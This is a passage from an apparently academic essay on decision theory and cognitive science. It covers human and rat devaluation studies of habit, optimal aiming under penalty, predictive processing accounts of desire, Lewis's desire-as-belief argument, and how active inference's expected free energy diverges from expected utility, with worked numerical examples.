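If overtraining turns a rat's actions into habits, it should do the same to people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that it does. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three, and then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than the one-day group did.

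*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to make people less sensitive to what their actions were worth by training them longer. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group of 36 had two training trials with each signal, and another group of 38 had 33 trials with each. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. Of the other four experiments, one used a loud noise, one used a task that measures slips of action, and two used Tricomi's own procedure.

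Two later teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of training either. In both studies, most participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack even after one day of training, and both teams suggested that the task creates habits almost immediately. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may want to take it home, or may think that earning more looks good to the experimenter.

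They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, and then announced that one of the two would lose money. Of 107 students, 71 fell into a group that clearly cut back on the devalued item. The share was 31 of 55 after brief training and 40 of 52 after long training, so the overtrained students looked less habitual. Students who rated the devalued item as less unpleasant also cut back less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relation when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments.

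The correlations are modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so a failure to devalue the reward may not explain every case. But they expose a weakness in the test, because persistent pressing is a sign of habit only if the experimenter knows what the person wants. Someone with a goal the experimenter hasn't noticed, such as getting a snack for later, would press just as persistently.

People may form habits and also be good at overriding them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants responded habitually when they had to answer very fast but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare.

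Laboratory training may also be too short and too unlike daily life to form habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, put a game on people's own phones. Participants could open it at any time to dig for gold worth real money, and each visit cost a little. One group learned on day 3, and two others on day 10, that their warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. By the study's statistical model, visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the day-3 group, but only to about 23% and 28% in the two day-10 groups.

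This is the sort of overtraining effect that the laboratory studies had failed to find, but the evidence for it is not entirely solid, because a separate measure of how much each person adapted showed no difference between short and long training.

### Aiming beside a penalty

People can take account of risk even in fast movements that leave little time for deliberation. In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked people to touch a small target on a screen within 700 milliseconds. A hit earned 100 points, but a penalty region lay beside the target or overlapped it, and people could lose up to 500 points by touching that region. At that speed, no one can touch exactly where they aim, so the best place to aim depends on the penalty, the overlap, and how widely the person's touches scatter.

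A one-dimensional version with invented measurements shows what solving the problem requires. The target is 18 millimetres wide. The penalty zone covers the target's left half and the 9 millimetres to the left of the target. Touches scatter around the aiming point with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, and a touch in the overlap counts for both.

| Aim, right of centre | Expected points, penalty 100 | Expected points, penalty 500 |
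|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 47.6 | −152.4 |
| 4.5 mm | 73.9 | 21.8 |
| 7.4 mm | 62.3 | 49.5 |

The best aiming point is 4.5 millimetres to the right when the penalty is 100, and about 7.4 millimetres when it is 500. A steadier person, with a scatter of 2 millimetres, should aim only 5.2 millimetres to the right for the larger penalty. The best action here depends on the amount of noise, unlike in the example of the thermostat with quadratic loss.

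People in the experiment shifted their aim away from the penalty region, and shifted it further when the penalty was larger. Their earnings were close to the highest that could be expected of anyone whose movements varied as much as theirs. The motor system can therefore nearly maximise expected gain, at least when the layout is simple and the movements are practised.

It might do so without comparing aiming points. If we ignore the tiny chance of missing at the far edges, the best aim in the example is

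4.5 + (scatter²/9) × ln(penalty/100)

A motor system that had acquired a rule like this could apply it directly, without comparing outcomes, just as a thermostat could compute its gain from a penalty on effort. Good aim is therefore better evidence for the as-if reading, which requires only that behaviour match a maximiser's, than for the claim that the motor system compares options.

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) had the same participants choose between money lotteries and between movement tasks with matching prizes and chances of success. The participants took more risks with the movements. They valued the money similarly in both tasks. With the lotteries they gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as people usually do, but with the movements they did the opposite. So even a person whose aim is nearly optimal may misjudge probabilities when choosing which target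 to try for, and her errors depend on the form of the choice.

### Butterfill's argument

In his lecture notes *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill sets out a problem that decision theory may face if habits and goal-directed actions exist side by side. Jeffrey claimed that decision theory explains what subjective probability and desirability *are*. These notions belong to the goal-directed process, which maximises expected utility. But habitual processes dominate some actions, and the two kinds of process can conflict. Some actions therefore don't maximise expected utility, and the conclusion of Butterfill's argument is that decision theory can't explain what belief and desire are.

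Butterfill regards decision theory as a model with several uses, and the argument is an objection only to this one. Someone could still use the theory to predict actions or to say what an ideally rational agent would do.

One reply he considers distinguishes what a system achieves from how it achieves it. Expected utility describes what the system achieves, and habits could be part of how. Suppose working out the best action uses up 1 unit of value every time. A habit uses up none but goes wrong one time in fifty, when it loses 20 units. The habit loses 0.4 units on average, so an agent that must choose one policy does better with the habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* develops a similar model, which weighs the speed of habits against the accuracy of goal-directed control. Its designers tested it on the overtraining effect by changing the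 value of the food from +1 to −1.

This answers the charge that habits make no sense for a maximiser, but the fiftieth action is still not a good one, because the agent loses 20 by it. A defender of the as-if reading could also credit the overtrained rat with a fondness for pressing and a belief that no pellets will come. The rat would then be maximising both when it presses an empty lever and when it stops after the pellets return. But our only evidence for either the fondness or the belief is that the rat kept pressing, so the theory would add nothing to what we had already seen.

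A better answer is to question the last step. Decision theory could explain belief and desire by their role in goal-directed action, even if other things, such as the sneeze reflex, also move the body. Accepting this answer means giving up the claim that every instrumental action maximises expected utility. It also requires a way to tell which actions are goal-directed. The devaluation test is one way, though an imperfect one.

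The argument also needs both processes to exist in the same animal, and the best evidence for that comes from studies of rats' brains. Nelson describes how rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to the value of food after training that makes other rats press out of habit. Damage to the rear of its inner part has the reverse effect. Coutureau and Killcross (2003) overtrained rats until they pressed regardless of what the food was worth, then temporarily inactivated part of their frontal cortex. The rats' pressing depended on the food's value again, so they had still known that pressing produced the food, but the habit had kept that knowledge from affecting what they did.

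## Can predictions do the work of desires?

A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets that made it ill seems to be in two different states. It expects pressing to produce pellets, but it no longer wants them. Philosophers call this division *Humean*, after David Hume. Beliefs represent how things are and should change when they don't match the world, whereas desires move an agent to act, and an unmet desire gives it a motive to change the world. Predictive processing seems to leave out desire, because nothing in a brain that only makes predictions and reduces their errors looks like wanting.

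### Raising an arm by predicting it

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* how a prediction replaces a motor command. When a woman raises her arm, her brain first predicts the signals that her muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up. This prediction is false, because the arm is still at her side. In perception the brain would correct the prediction, but here it holds the prediction firm, and her reflexes contract her muscles until the predicted signals arrive.

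Whether the brain revises a prediction or moves the arm depends on *precision*, the weight it gives to each prediction and each signal. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high for anything the brain expects to vary little. To raise an arm, the brain has to give high precision to the prediction and low precision to the evidence that the arm is still down.

In Powers's theory, a higher control loop moves a limb by changing the reference values of the limb's reflexes. In *active inference*, the mathematical form of predictive processing in which inference selects actions as well as perceptions, the reference values are predictions. In *Active inference and robot control* (2016), Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues moved a simulated robot arm this way and varied the noise in its vision and sense of position to find out when its movements stayed accurate.

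### A thermostat made of predictions

The heated room shows how the mathematics works. Let y be the thermometer's reading and μ the device's estimate of the temperature. The device predicts that the room is at 20 degrees. It tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

F = ½ × [s × (y − μ)² + p × (μ − 20)²]

Here s is the precision of the thermometer and p is the precision of the prediction. F is a simple case of *free energy*, which measures how badly the device's estimate fits both its evidence and its expectations. The device can reduce F through perception, by changing μ, or through action, by heating the room and so changing y. Suppose the reading is 16 and s is 1. If perception settles first, the push to the heater equals the remaining gap between the estimate and the reading.

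| Precision of the prediction | Estimate | Push on the heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 18.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 19.96 | 3.96 |

With a weak prediction, the device's estimate falls close to the cold reading, so the device hardly heats the room. With a very strong prediction, the estimate stays near 20 and the push is almost exactly 20 minus the reading, which is the error that an ordinary thermostat corrects.

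*PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) derives a standard industrial controller in this way. A PID controller has the two terms of the thermostat with the running sum, which engineers call proportional and integral, plus a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. More than 90% of industrial controllers use all three terms or just the first two.

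Baltieri and Buckley gave their agent predictions about a reading, its rate of change and its acceleration. They made the predictions much weightier than the sensory evidence, and assumed that the agent's model of the world settles very quickly at the target. The agent's estimates then stay at the predicted values. They also assumed that one unit of action raises the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration by one unit each. For a fixed target, the rule for action becomes

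rate of change of action = π₀ × (target − y) − π₁ × y′ − π₂ × y″

where y′ and y″ are the reading's rate of change and acceleration, and the three π's are the precisions of the sensory signals. This is the equation of a PID controller in what engineers call its velocity form. Adding up the first term over time gives the integral term, so π₀ is the integral gain. In the same way π₁ is the proportional gain and π₂ the derivative gain. The thermostat that combined a gain of 0.5 with a running sum weighted by 0.1 would therefore have a precision of 0.5 for the rate of change and 0.1 for the temperature itself.

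Baltieri and Buckley tested a version without the derivative term on a simulated car with a target speed of 10 km/h. When an outside force such as wind changed the car's speed, the controller brought it back to the target, although its model did not represent wind. When they let the precisions adapt to the errors, the controller responded to disturbances more quickly, but the car's speed also varied more.

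The derivation depends on a model that is false in several ways. For example, it assumes that one unit of action raises a car's speed and its acceleration equally, which is impossible. Baltieri and Buckley answer that a model doesn't need to be accurate to control something well enough. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent moves a block to a target as if an imaginary spring were pulling it there. The block reaches the target even though the agent's estimates of its position and speed are very inaccurate throughout.

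In a note to *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein relays another philosopher's worry about taking such estimates literally. If we perceive whatever our brain currently predicts, we would act because we hallucinated the goal, which is absurd. The thermostat with the strong prediction does estimate that a 16-degree room is at 19.96 degrees, but a woman raising her arm doesn't feel that it is already up. So the "belief" that drives the movement can't be her ordinary belief about where her arm is.

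*Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, describes the equivalence as useful because it makes the assumptions of PID control explicit and suggests how to extend it to harder problems. But the equivalence doesn't show that the reference value is a belief rather than a desire, and Baltieri and Buckley use both "priors" and "desires" for it. The equivalence also qualifies Kennaway's claim that controllers do without prediction, because a "prediction" of 20 degrees in a room at 16 isn't a forecast.

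### Control or information

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed, extends this approach from brains to anything that persists. It holds that such a system will at least appear to model its surroundings and minimise free energy. *PCT vs. FEP* (2025) compares the principle with Powers's perceptual control theory. Both describe a closed loop between an organism and its environment. Powers starts with control, and his loops do not need to update an internal model. Friston instead starts with information and derives control from reducing uncertainty about how to bring about preferred perceptions.

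The two theories also have different standards of evidence. A model in perceptual control theory has to specify the quantity the organism controls and the physical mechanism that controls it. A free energy model only has to predict or reproduce the organism's behaviour, and its equations may not correspond to any of the organism's parts.

The comparison uses the bacterium *E. coli*, which can either swim on or tumble into a random new direction. In Marken and Powers's model, the bacterium perceives how directly it is heading towards food, and it tumbles when the accumulated difference between this perception and a reference value reaches a threshold. The free energy version has probabilities for what the bacterium will observe in each state, how its actions change the state, and which state it starts in, plus a separate list of preferences. With suitable settings, both simulated bacteria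 reached the target.

*PCT vs. FEP* argues that perceptual control theory is formally a subset of the free energy framework. Its proof is more of a sketch, with diagrams that simplify the full mathematics as pseudocode simplifies a program. The paper also concedes that modelling the bacterium doesn't require the mathematics specific to free energy. Even if the free energy framework can describe more systems, it doesn't necessarily explain the bacterium better.

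### One state with two jobs

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that predictive processing has no separate state for desire and argues that it doesn't need one. On his account, desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions, some of which can bring about action. A single construct therefore plays the roles of both belief and desire.

On Junker and colleagues' account of Clark's view, a thirsty person predicts what she would perceive if she were drinking. The prediction is like a belief because it represents what would follow from her action, and like a desire because it tends to make itself true. Its precision relative to other predictions determines how strongly it motivates her. Clark thinks this could be a richer way to think about choice. Predictions can cover longer or shorter times, so one about this week's diet can compete with one about the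 next mouthful. They can also direct attention. If two films overlap on a screen, a person can attend to one by predicting that she is seeing it, which raises the precision she expects of its images.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also argue that motivation consists in giving some predictions priority over others. *Born to Act*, a preprint, instead treats desire as deferred action. All these proposals have to explain why an agent acts to make some predictions true but revises others to fit the world.

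### The dark room

If an agent only wants to avoid prediction errors, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. In 1992, the mathematician David Mumford noted that a cortex striving for perfect prediction resembles someone seeking Nirvana, though he didn't mean this as an objection. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room objection as a group of related worries rather than one argument.

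The usual reply is that an animal also has *optimistic* predictions about its own body that resist revision, such as that its stomach will be full and its temperature will be about 37°C. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to what it observes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an animal gives a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to being hungry, and that ordinary life outside brings 2 units of surprise. Staying hungry in the dark brings 4.6 units, while going out and eating brings about 2.01, so the animal should leave.

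This answers the simplest version of the objection, but only by assuming that the animal has suitable predictions for each of its needs. Klein argues that solutions within predictive coding either get behaviour wrong or require too much computation. He adds that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, also objects that correcting errors can be too slow. Suppose someone opens her front door and finds an elephant in the living room. If her higher-level model receives only the signal "wrong" after each guess, it may need a great many guesses. If it receives a full description of the difference between her guess and the elephant, the brain might as well have sent a description of the elephant. Even Conant and Ashby considered error-driven regulation primitive,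 and Klein takes them to suggest that pre-emptive control evolved to overcome its limits. He grants that prediction errors work well in some places, including motor control and reward learning, and objects only to making them the brain's sole method.

### Contaminated water

In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein sets out a harder problem, which Junker and colleagues reconstruct. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes someone drink. It has to resist revision, or the brain could remove the prediction error by ceasing to predict a drink. But when she learns the water is contaminated, she should stop drinking it, so the prediction has to change.

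Making the prediction moderately resistant to change doesn't help. Suppose it is based on ten earlier occasions when she was thirsty, and she drank on nine of them. After ten more thirsty occasions without water, the proportion falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so her drive to drink halves just when she needs water most. If the prediction instead has the weight of 10,000 occasions, the drought hardly changes it, but ten occasions on which she avoided the contaminated water would hardly change it either.

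A defender could add an exception to the prediction, "unless the water is contaminated". But the agent would need another exception for salt water, another for water that belongs to somebody else, and so on for every situation it might meet. The exceptions also can't be ordinary evidence for or against the prediction, since long thirst would then count as evidence too. On the Humean view, the agent keeps the same beliefs about thirst and water and changes only how much it wants this water.

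Clark would reply that context changes precision, so learning about the contamination lowers the weight of the prediction that she will drink. This describes the right result but doesn't yet explain why news of contamination lowers the weight while a long drought doesn't. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts precision to suit its purposes, the account either relies on desire after all or needs a second agent inside the first to make the adjustments.

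The devaluation experiments raise a similar problem. A prediction of pressing that resists revision fits the overtrained rats fairly well. It fits the briefly trained rats less well, because they pressed less without any further experience of what pressing produced.

### Ranking actions without values

An agent often has to choose among several available actions. Junker and colleagues report Klein's objection that ranking them quickly becomes unmanageable if the agent must specify each action by a long series of conditional predictions, with no separate value for the results. They add that reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which compute probabilities and values separately, have had considerable success in explaining data.

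The defender answers that the agent acts on the most precise prediction. In the mushroom case, "I eat it" competes with "I leave it", and the walker's precisions could certainly be set so that she leaves it. But in her decision table, a field guide changes only the credences, and starvation changes only a utility. If precision alone ranks her actions, both have to change it, and the theory needs an account of how much each should do so. That account would have to capture how much she values each outcome, as the utilities do in the table.

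Junker and colleagues also discuss Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. If both predictions are equally precise, nothing in the theory breaks the tie. A defender can say that random noise in the brain breaks it, but Junker and colleagues reply that this denies that real ties exist. Their reply seems too quick, because noise could settle a tie between options that the donkey values equally. The principle of maximising expected utility doesn't break ties either. Their objection is stronger against a defender who infers from the donkey's choice that one prediction must have been more precise all along, much as the as-if reading infers preferences from choices. That inference makes it impossible for anyone to act against her strongest motive.

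### Lewis on desire as belief

Klein's challenge draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1988 and 1996 that desires can't be beliefs about what is good. Lewis argued against the *desire-as-belief thesis*, which says that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. He used Jeffrey's decision theory, which weights outcomes by their probability given the act. He also assumed *invariance*, which says that learning that something is true doesn't change how much a person desires it. Invariance is plausible because the value of an act in Jeffrey's theory already reflects what would be likely if she performed it.

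Suppose a woman is unsure whether she will help an old lady across the street and whether helping would be good. (The lady may not want to cross.) Her credences are:

| | Helping would be good | Helping would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She doesn't help | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that helping would be good is 0.6, so by the thesis her desire to help is also 0.6. If she learns that she will help, her credence that it would be good is 0.3/0.5, still 0.6. So far the thesis and invariance are consistent.

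Now a reliable friend tells her only that either she will help or helping would be good, or both. This excludes the bottom right cell, and the other three credences rise to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375:

| | Helping would be good | Helping would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| She doesn't help | 0.375 | 0 |

Her credence that helping would be good is now 0.75, and so is her desire to help. If she then learned that she will help, her credence would fall to 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, and her desire would fall with it, which would violate invariance. So the thesis can be true of her at one moment, but it can't remain true after every piece of evidence that a rational person might receive. The exceptions are trivial, such as a woman who was certain from the start that helping would be good.

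Philosophers have found several ways to avoid Lewis's result. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If helping is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, the strength of her desire to help is 5. This claim is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests adopting a causal version of decision theory, or restricting Lewis's result to extremely idealised agents. *Desire Beyond Belief* uses the possibility that "right" is indexical, like "here", so that what the woman believes when she calls an act right may change with her state of mind.

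The most direct reply is to reject invariance. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* (2016) shows that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the theory that Lewis was using, in which anything a person is already certain of has zero desirability because it would be no news to her. This is a serious flaw in Lewis's argument. However, the paper also refutes the simplest versions of the thesis he attacked, those with only two levels of goodness, without assuming invariance.

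Lewis's result has only a limited bearing on predictive processing. His opponents identify the desire to drink with the belief that drinking would be *good*, whereas Clark identifies it with a prediction of *drinking*, which might not be about goodness at all. If such predictions were ordinary credences, Clark's view would fail even sooner, because learning that she will drink would raise an agent's credence to 1, and her desire with it. But stubborn predictions don't change with the evidence as credences do, so neither this objection nor Lewis's result applies to them directly. Lewis's more general point from 1996 does apply: "Any values can go with any credences." A theory with only one kind of state has to explain how two people can agree about the water and differ about whether to drink it.

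### Preferences kept apart from beliefs

Junker and colleagues argue that this debate conflates two theories. In one, which they call *optimistic predictive processing*, an agent acts because it stubbornly expects favourable observations, and it tends to misrepresent its surroundings as more favourable than they are. In a 2009 simulation, for example, Friston and colleagues showed an agent the correct sequence of movements and then let it act. The agent made its observations match what it had learned to expect, without having to discover what was worth doing.

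The other, *preference predictive processing*, goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. The agent predicts what it would observe under each of its *policies*, or possible courses of action. It favours policies with low *expected free energy*, a score that combines distance from preferred outcomes with remaining uncertainty. The agent would only explore if it had no preferences, and it would pursue its preferred outcomes directly once it had nothing left to learn.

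In the standard version, the agent keeps its information in separate tables. Table A contains the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and table B contains the probability that a policy will lead from one state to another. Table C contains the *preference distribution*, whose probabilities represent how much the agent wants each observation.

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but doesn't know which parts of its world are which colour. It explores and finds only blue. Table A changes, and the agent comes to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red because Table C doesn't change. It can therefore believe that its world is one way while wanting it to be another, as the Humean view requires.

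An example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. Suppose the agent starts with a preference of 0.9 for red and no idea what colours to expect. After it observes blue 100 times, its expectation of blue is about 0.99 and its preference for red is still 0.9. Now suppose an agent uses one table for both preferences and expectations, and starts with 0.9 for red, weighted as ten observations. After the same 100 observations, its value for red would be only about 0.08. It would have stopped wanting red because it had never seen any. Giving the starting value much more weight would preserve the preference, but the agent's predictions would then barely change with evidence.

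Separate tables also solve the problem of the contaminated water, because the agent can lower the entry for drinking it in table C without changing its beliefs about thirst and taps. A dieter can represent that cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still favour a policy of eating something healthier, whereas an optimistic agent would have to stubbornly predict that she won't eat the cake.

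In their 2022 textbook on active inference, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston resist this reading. They write that a preference for a course of action is simply a belief about what the agent will do and encounter, and that this replaces the notion of value. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" here just means a probability distribution, and that whether the distribution is a desire depends on how the agent uses it. The agent uses the distribution in table C as the standard for selecting policies and doesn't correct it when the world fails to match, so it is a desire, whatever its mathematical form.

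Their answer holds only if experience changes table C by different rules from the other tables. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues proposed that an agent learns its preferences by the same Bayesian updating as its beliefs, so that it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, infers that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In Sajid and colleagues' own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles. People can learn from one bite that they dislike a food, largely regardless of what they have eaten most often before.

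Junker and colleagues think that whether the free energy principle rules out desires depends on how we read it. The principle seems to describe every lasting system without referring to desires. But if it means only that we can describe such systems *as if* they minimise free energy, it places no limit on the mechanisms inside them, and those mechanisms may include desires.

They conclude that predictive processing can't both have few constructs and explain everything. If it uses only stubborn predictions, it stays simple but has trouble explaining learned values, ties and conflicts between desires. A preference distribution that changes by its own rules lets it explain much more, but the theory then has counterparts of both beliefs and desires. This version also has a list of policies, an estimate of what each would lead to, and a score for comparing them, so an agent that follows the policy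 with the best score is a chooser by the definition used here.

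## Is minimising expected free energy the same as maximising expected utility?

An active inference agent with its own preference distribution ranks policies by expected free energy, while the decision theorist's agent ranks options by expected utility. The two rankings often agree, but active inference is not just a rewriting of the decision theorist's formula, because in some simple cases minimising expected free energy leads to choices that no assignment of utilities to the outcomes could justify.

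### How a policy gets its score

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with food in either the left arm or the right arm. It thinks the two equally likely. It can walk into an arm or first read one of two signs. The clear sign points to the food 90% of the time, and the faded sign points the wrong way as often as the right way. The agent's preference distribution gives 0.45 to finding food, 0.05 to finding an empty arm, and 0.25 each to seeing an arrow that points left and one that points right. (The figures are invented.)

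To score a policy, the agent forecasts the hidden states that the policy would lead to, and then what it would observe in each. Let q(s) and q(o) be the forecast probabilities of state *s* and observation *o*, let c(o) be the observation's probability in the preference distribution, and let H(s) be the entropy of the observations in state *s*. The expected free energy is

G = Σₒ q(o) × ln(q(o)/c(o)) + Σₛ q(s) × H(s)

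The first sum is the *risk*. It measures how far the forecast is from the preference distribution, and it is zero only if they match exactly. The second is the *ambiguity*, which measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. The same quantity can also be written with its sign reversed:

−G = information gain + Σₒ q(o) × ln c(o)

Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The remaining sum is the expected log preference, which has the form of an expected utility with ln c(o) as the utility of each observation.

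| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clear sign | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | −1.386 | 1.018 |
| Walk into the left arm | 1.204 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.897 | 1.204 |
| Read the faded sign | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | −1.386 | 1.386 |

A lower G is better, so the agent reads the clear sign. If it used only expected log preference, it would rank the two signs equally, because over a single step that measure doesn't include what the agent could do with the information.

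*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard scheme. The agent gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the sequence's expected free energy, and then takes the action with the highest total probability. It scores a longer sequence by adding up the scores of its steps. To save computation, it can stop evaluating a sequence once the running total is much worse than the best score so far. The agent therefore chooses among options by ranking them, whether or not its ranking matches that of an expected-utility maximiser.

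### A lottery that beats its best prize

The two rankings can differ even when there are only two outcomes and the agent always sees which one it gets. Suppose the preference distribution gives 0.6 to outcome A and 0.4 to outcome B. Ambiguity is zero, so expected free energy equals the risk. For comparison, let a maximiser's utility for each outcome be the logarithm of that outcome's preference probability.

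| Prospect | Expected free energy (lower is better) | Expected utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| B for certain | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0 | −0.67 |

The maximiser takes A for certain. The active inference agent takes the lottery, because the lottery's probabilities exactly match its preference distribution. It does this even though it prefers A to B and the lottery can't give it anything better than A.

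Changing the utilities wouldn't make an expected utility maximiser always choose the same options as an agent that minimises expected free energy. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its prizes, so it can't be higher than the utility of the best prize. Expected free energy is not this kind of average, because the forecast probabilities also appear inside the logarithm.

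This violates one of the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility theory. The *independence axiom* says that if someone prefers prospect L to prospect M, she also prefers a lottery that gives L with probability p and otherwise N to one that gives M with probability p and otherwise N, whatever prospect N is. The agent prefers A to B, so the axiom applies with A as L and B as M. If p is 0.4 and N is also A, the first lottery gives A for certain, and the second gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. By the axiom, the agent should prefer A for certain, but it prefers the second lottery.

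A liking for variety doesn't explain why the agent prefers a lottery. A person who prefers curry to soup may still want soup two nights in five. If she plans a fixed rota with curry on three nights and soup on two, each night's dinner is certain, so with the same preference distribution every night, the rota scores 0.67 per dinner on average. That is worse than curry every night, at 0.51, and much worse than a nightly lottery, at 0. The rota already gives her variety, and the lottery adds only that she can't tell in advance what she will eat.

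Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, compare several planning methods on a choice between two actions, one with a certain outcome and the other with random outcomes. A planner that maximises expected utility weights each outcome's desirability by the probability that the action will produce it. A related method, which infers actions by assuming they will succeed, does the same. Friston and colleagues' 2013 version of active inference instead tries to match the whole desired distribution of outcomes. Their versions from 2015 onwards also penalise ambiguity, and Gottwald and Braun show that this can change which action the agent prefers, even if the predicted observations stay the same.

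The 60/40 lottery could be a sealed box that already contains either A or B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Opening it reveals a hidden fact, so the ambiguity is zero and G is zero. The lottery could also be a second box that produces A or B at random when opened, by a mechanism the agent knows completely. The agent then has nothing to learn about the hidden state, and the ambiguity and G are both 0.67, which is worse than the G of 0.51 for getting A for certain. The agent would therefore rank the first box above getting A for certain and the second box below it. A maximiser who cared only about getting A or B would be indifferent between the boxes. For the second box, G equals minus the expected log preference, so the two theories agree about actions from which the agent learns nothing.

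Gottwald and Braun also dispute that one principle generates all this behaviour. Modellers have combined the desired distribution with the agent's model of the world in at least two ways, neither of which follows from first principles. In the most popular version, perception and action effectively minimise two different free energies. A modeller who wants the agent to match its preferences has to build that in, much as a decision theorist has to supply a utility function.

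Whether people choose lotteries of this kind is an empirical question. Philipp Schwartenbeck and colleagues defended active inference's answer in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), and Da Costa and colleagues cite Schwartenbeck's work as evidence that people keep their options open. But expected utility theory can also explain why someone would choose an option with more varied outcomes. She may want to learn something useful for later, or her utility may rise more steeply for large prizes. A stronger test would offer her A for certain, B for certain and a lottery between them, with nothing useful to learn from the result. If she reliably preferred the lottery to both, no utilities for A and B could explain her choice.

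### Sharpening the preferences

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the two theories agree in a limiting case. They build the preference distribution from a reward R for each state:

preference for a state ∝ exp(β × R)

The number β determines how sharply the preferences favour the states with higher rewards. If nothing is hidden, the expected free energy of a policy is then

G = constant − β × expected reward − entropy of the future states

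As β grows, differences in expected reward outweigh any difference in entropy. In the limit, every policy that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several policies tie on expected reward, the agent chooses the one with the least predictable future, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

In the example with A and B, suppose the rewards are ln 0.6 and ln 0.4, so that β = 1 gives the original preferences. Raising β to 5 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12. Getting A for certain now scores 0.12 and the 60/40 lottery scores 0.26, so the agent takes A. But it would still prefer an 88/12 lottery, which scores 0. For every finite β, there is some lottery that the agent prefers to its favourite outcome. If the agent chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies, though, a large enough β will make it maximise expected reward.

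The proof doesn't restrict what R stands for. It could be a risk-averse person's utility for money, so the theorem covers expected utility in general. But the theorem assumes that the agent already knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, plans over a finite number of steps, and makes exact inferences about hidden states.

Even then, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that earns 6 or toss a fair coin. If it tosses the coin, it earns 10 for pressing the left button after heads or the right button after tails, and nothing otherwise. Each fixed sequence, such as "toss, then press left", earns 5 on average, so an agent that ranks fixed sequences takes the 6. An agent that plans to choose the button after seeing the coin will toss it and earn 10.

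A newer scheme, called *sophisticated inference*, solves this problem by finding the best last action for every situation and then working backwards, as in the calculation for the consultant with two projects. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit of sharp preferences this coincides with backward induction, the standard method for such problems, over any finite number of steps. They acknowledge that the scheme usually relies on approximate inference in practice, so its reward depends on how good the approximations are. A utility maximiser who ranked only fixed sequences would also miss the 10, so the error comes from the planning method, not from using preference distributions.

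### Is expected utility a special case?

Some proponents of active inference claim that it contains expected utility theory as a special case. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines two of their supporting examples, both set in a T-shaped maze where the agent has two moves. The reward is in the left or right arm, the other arm brings a punishment, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which arm has the reward.

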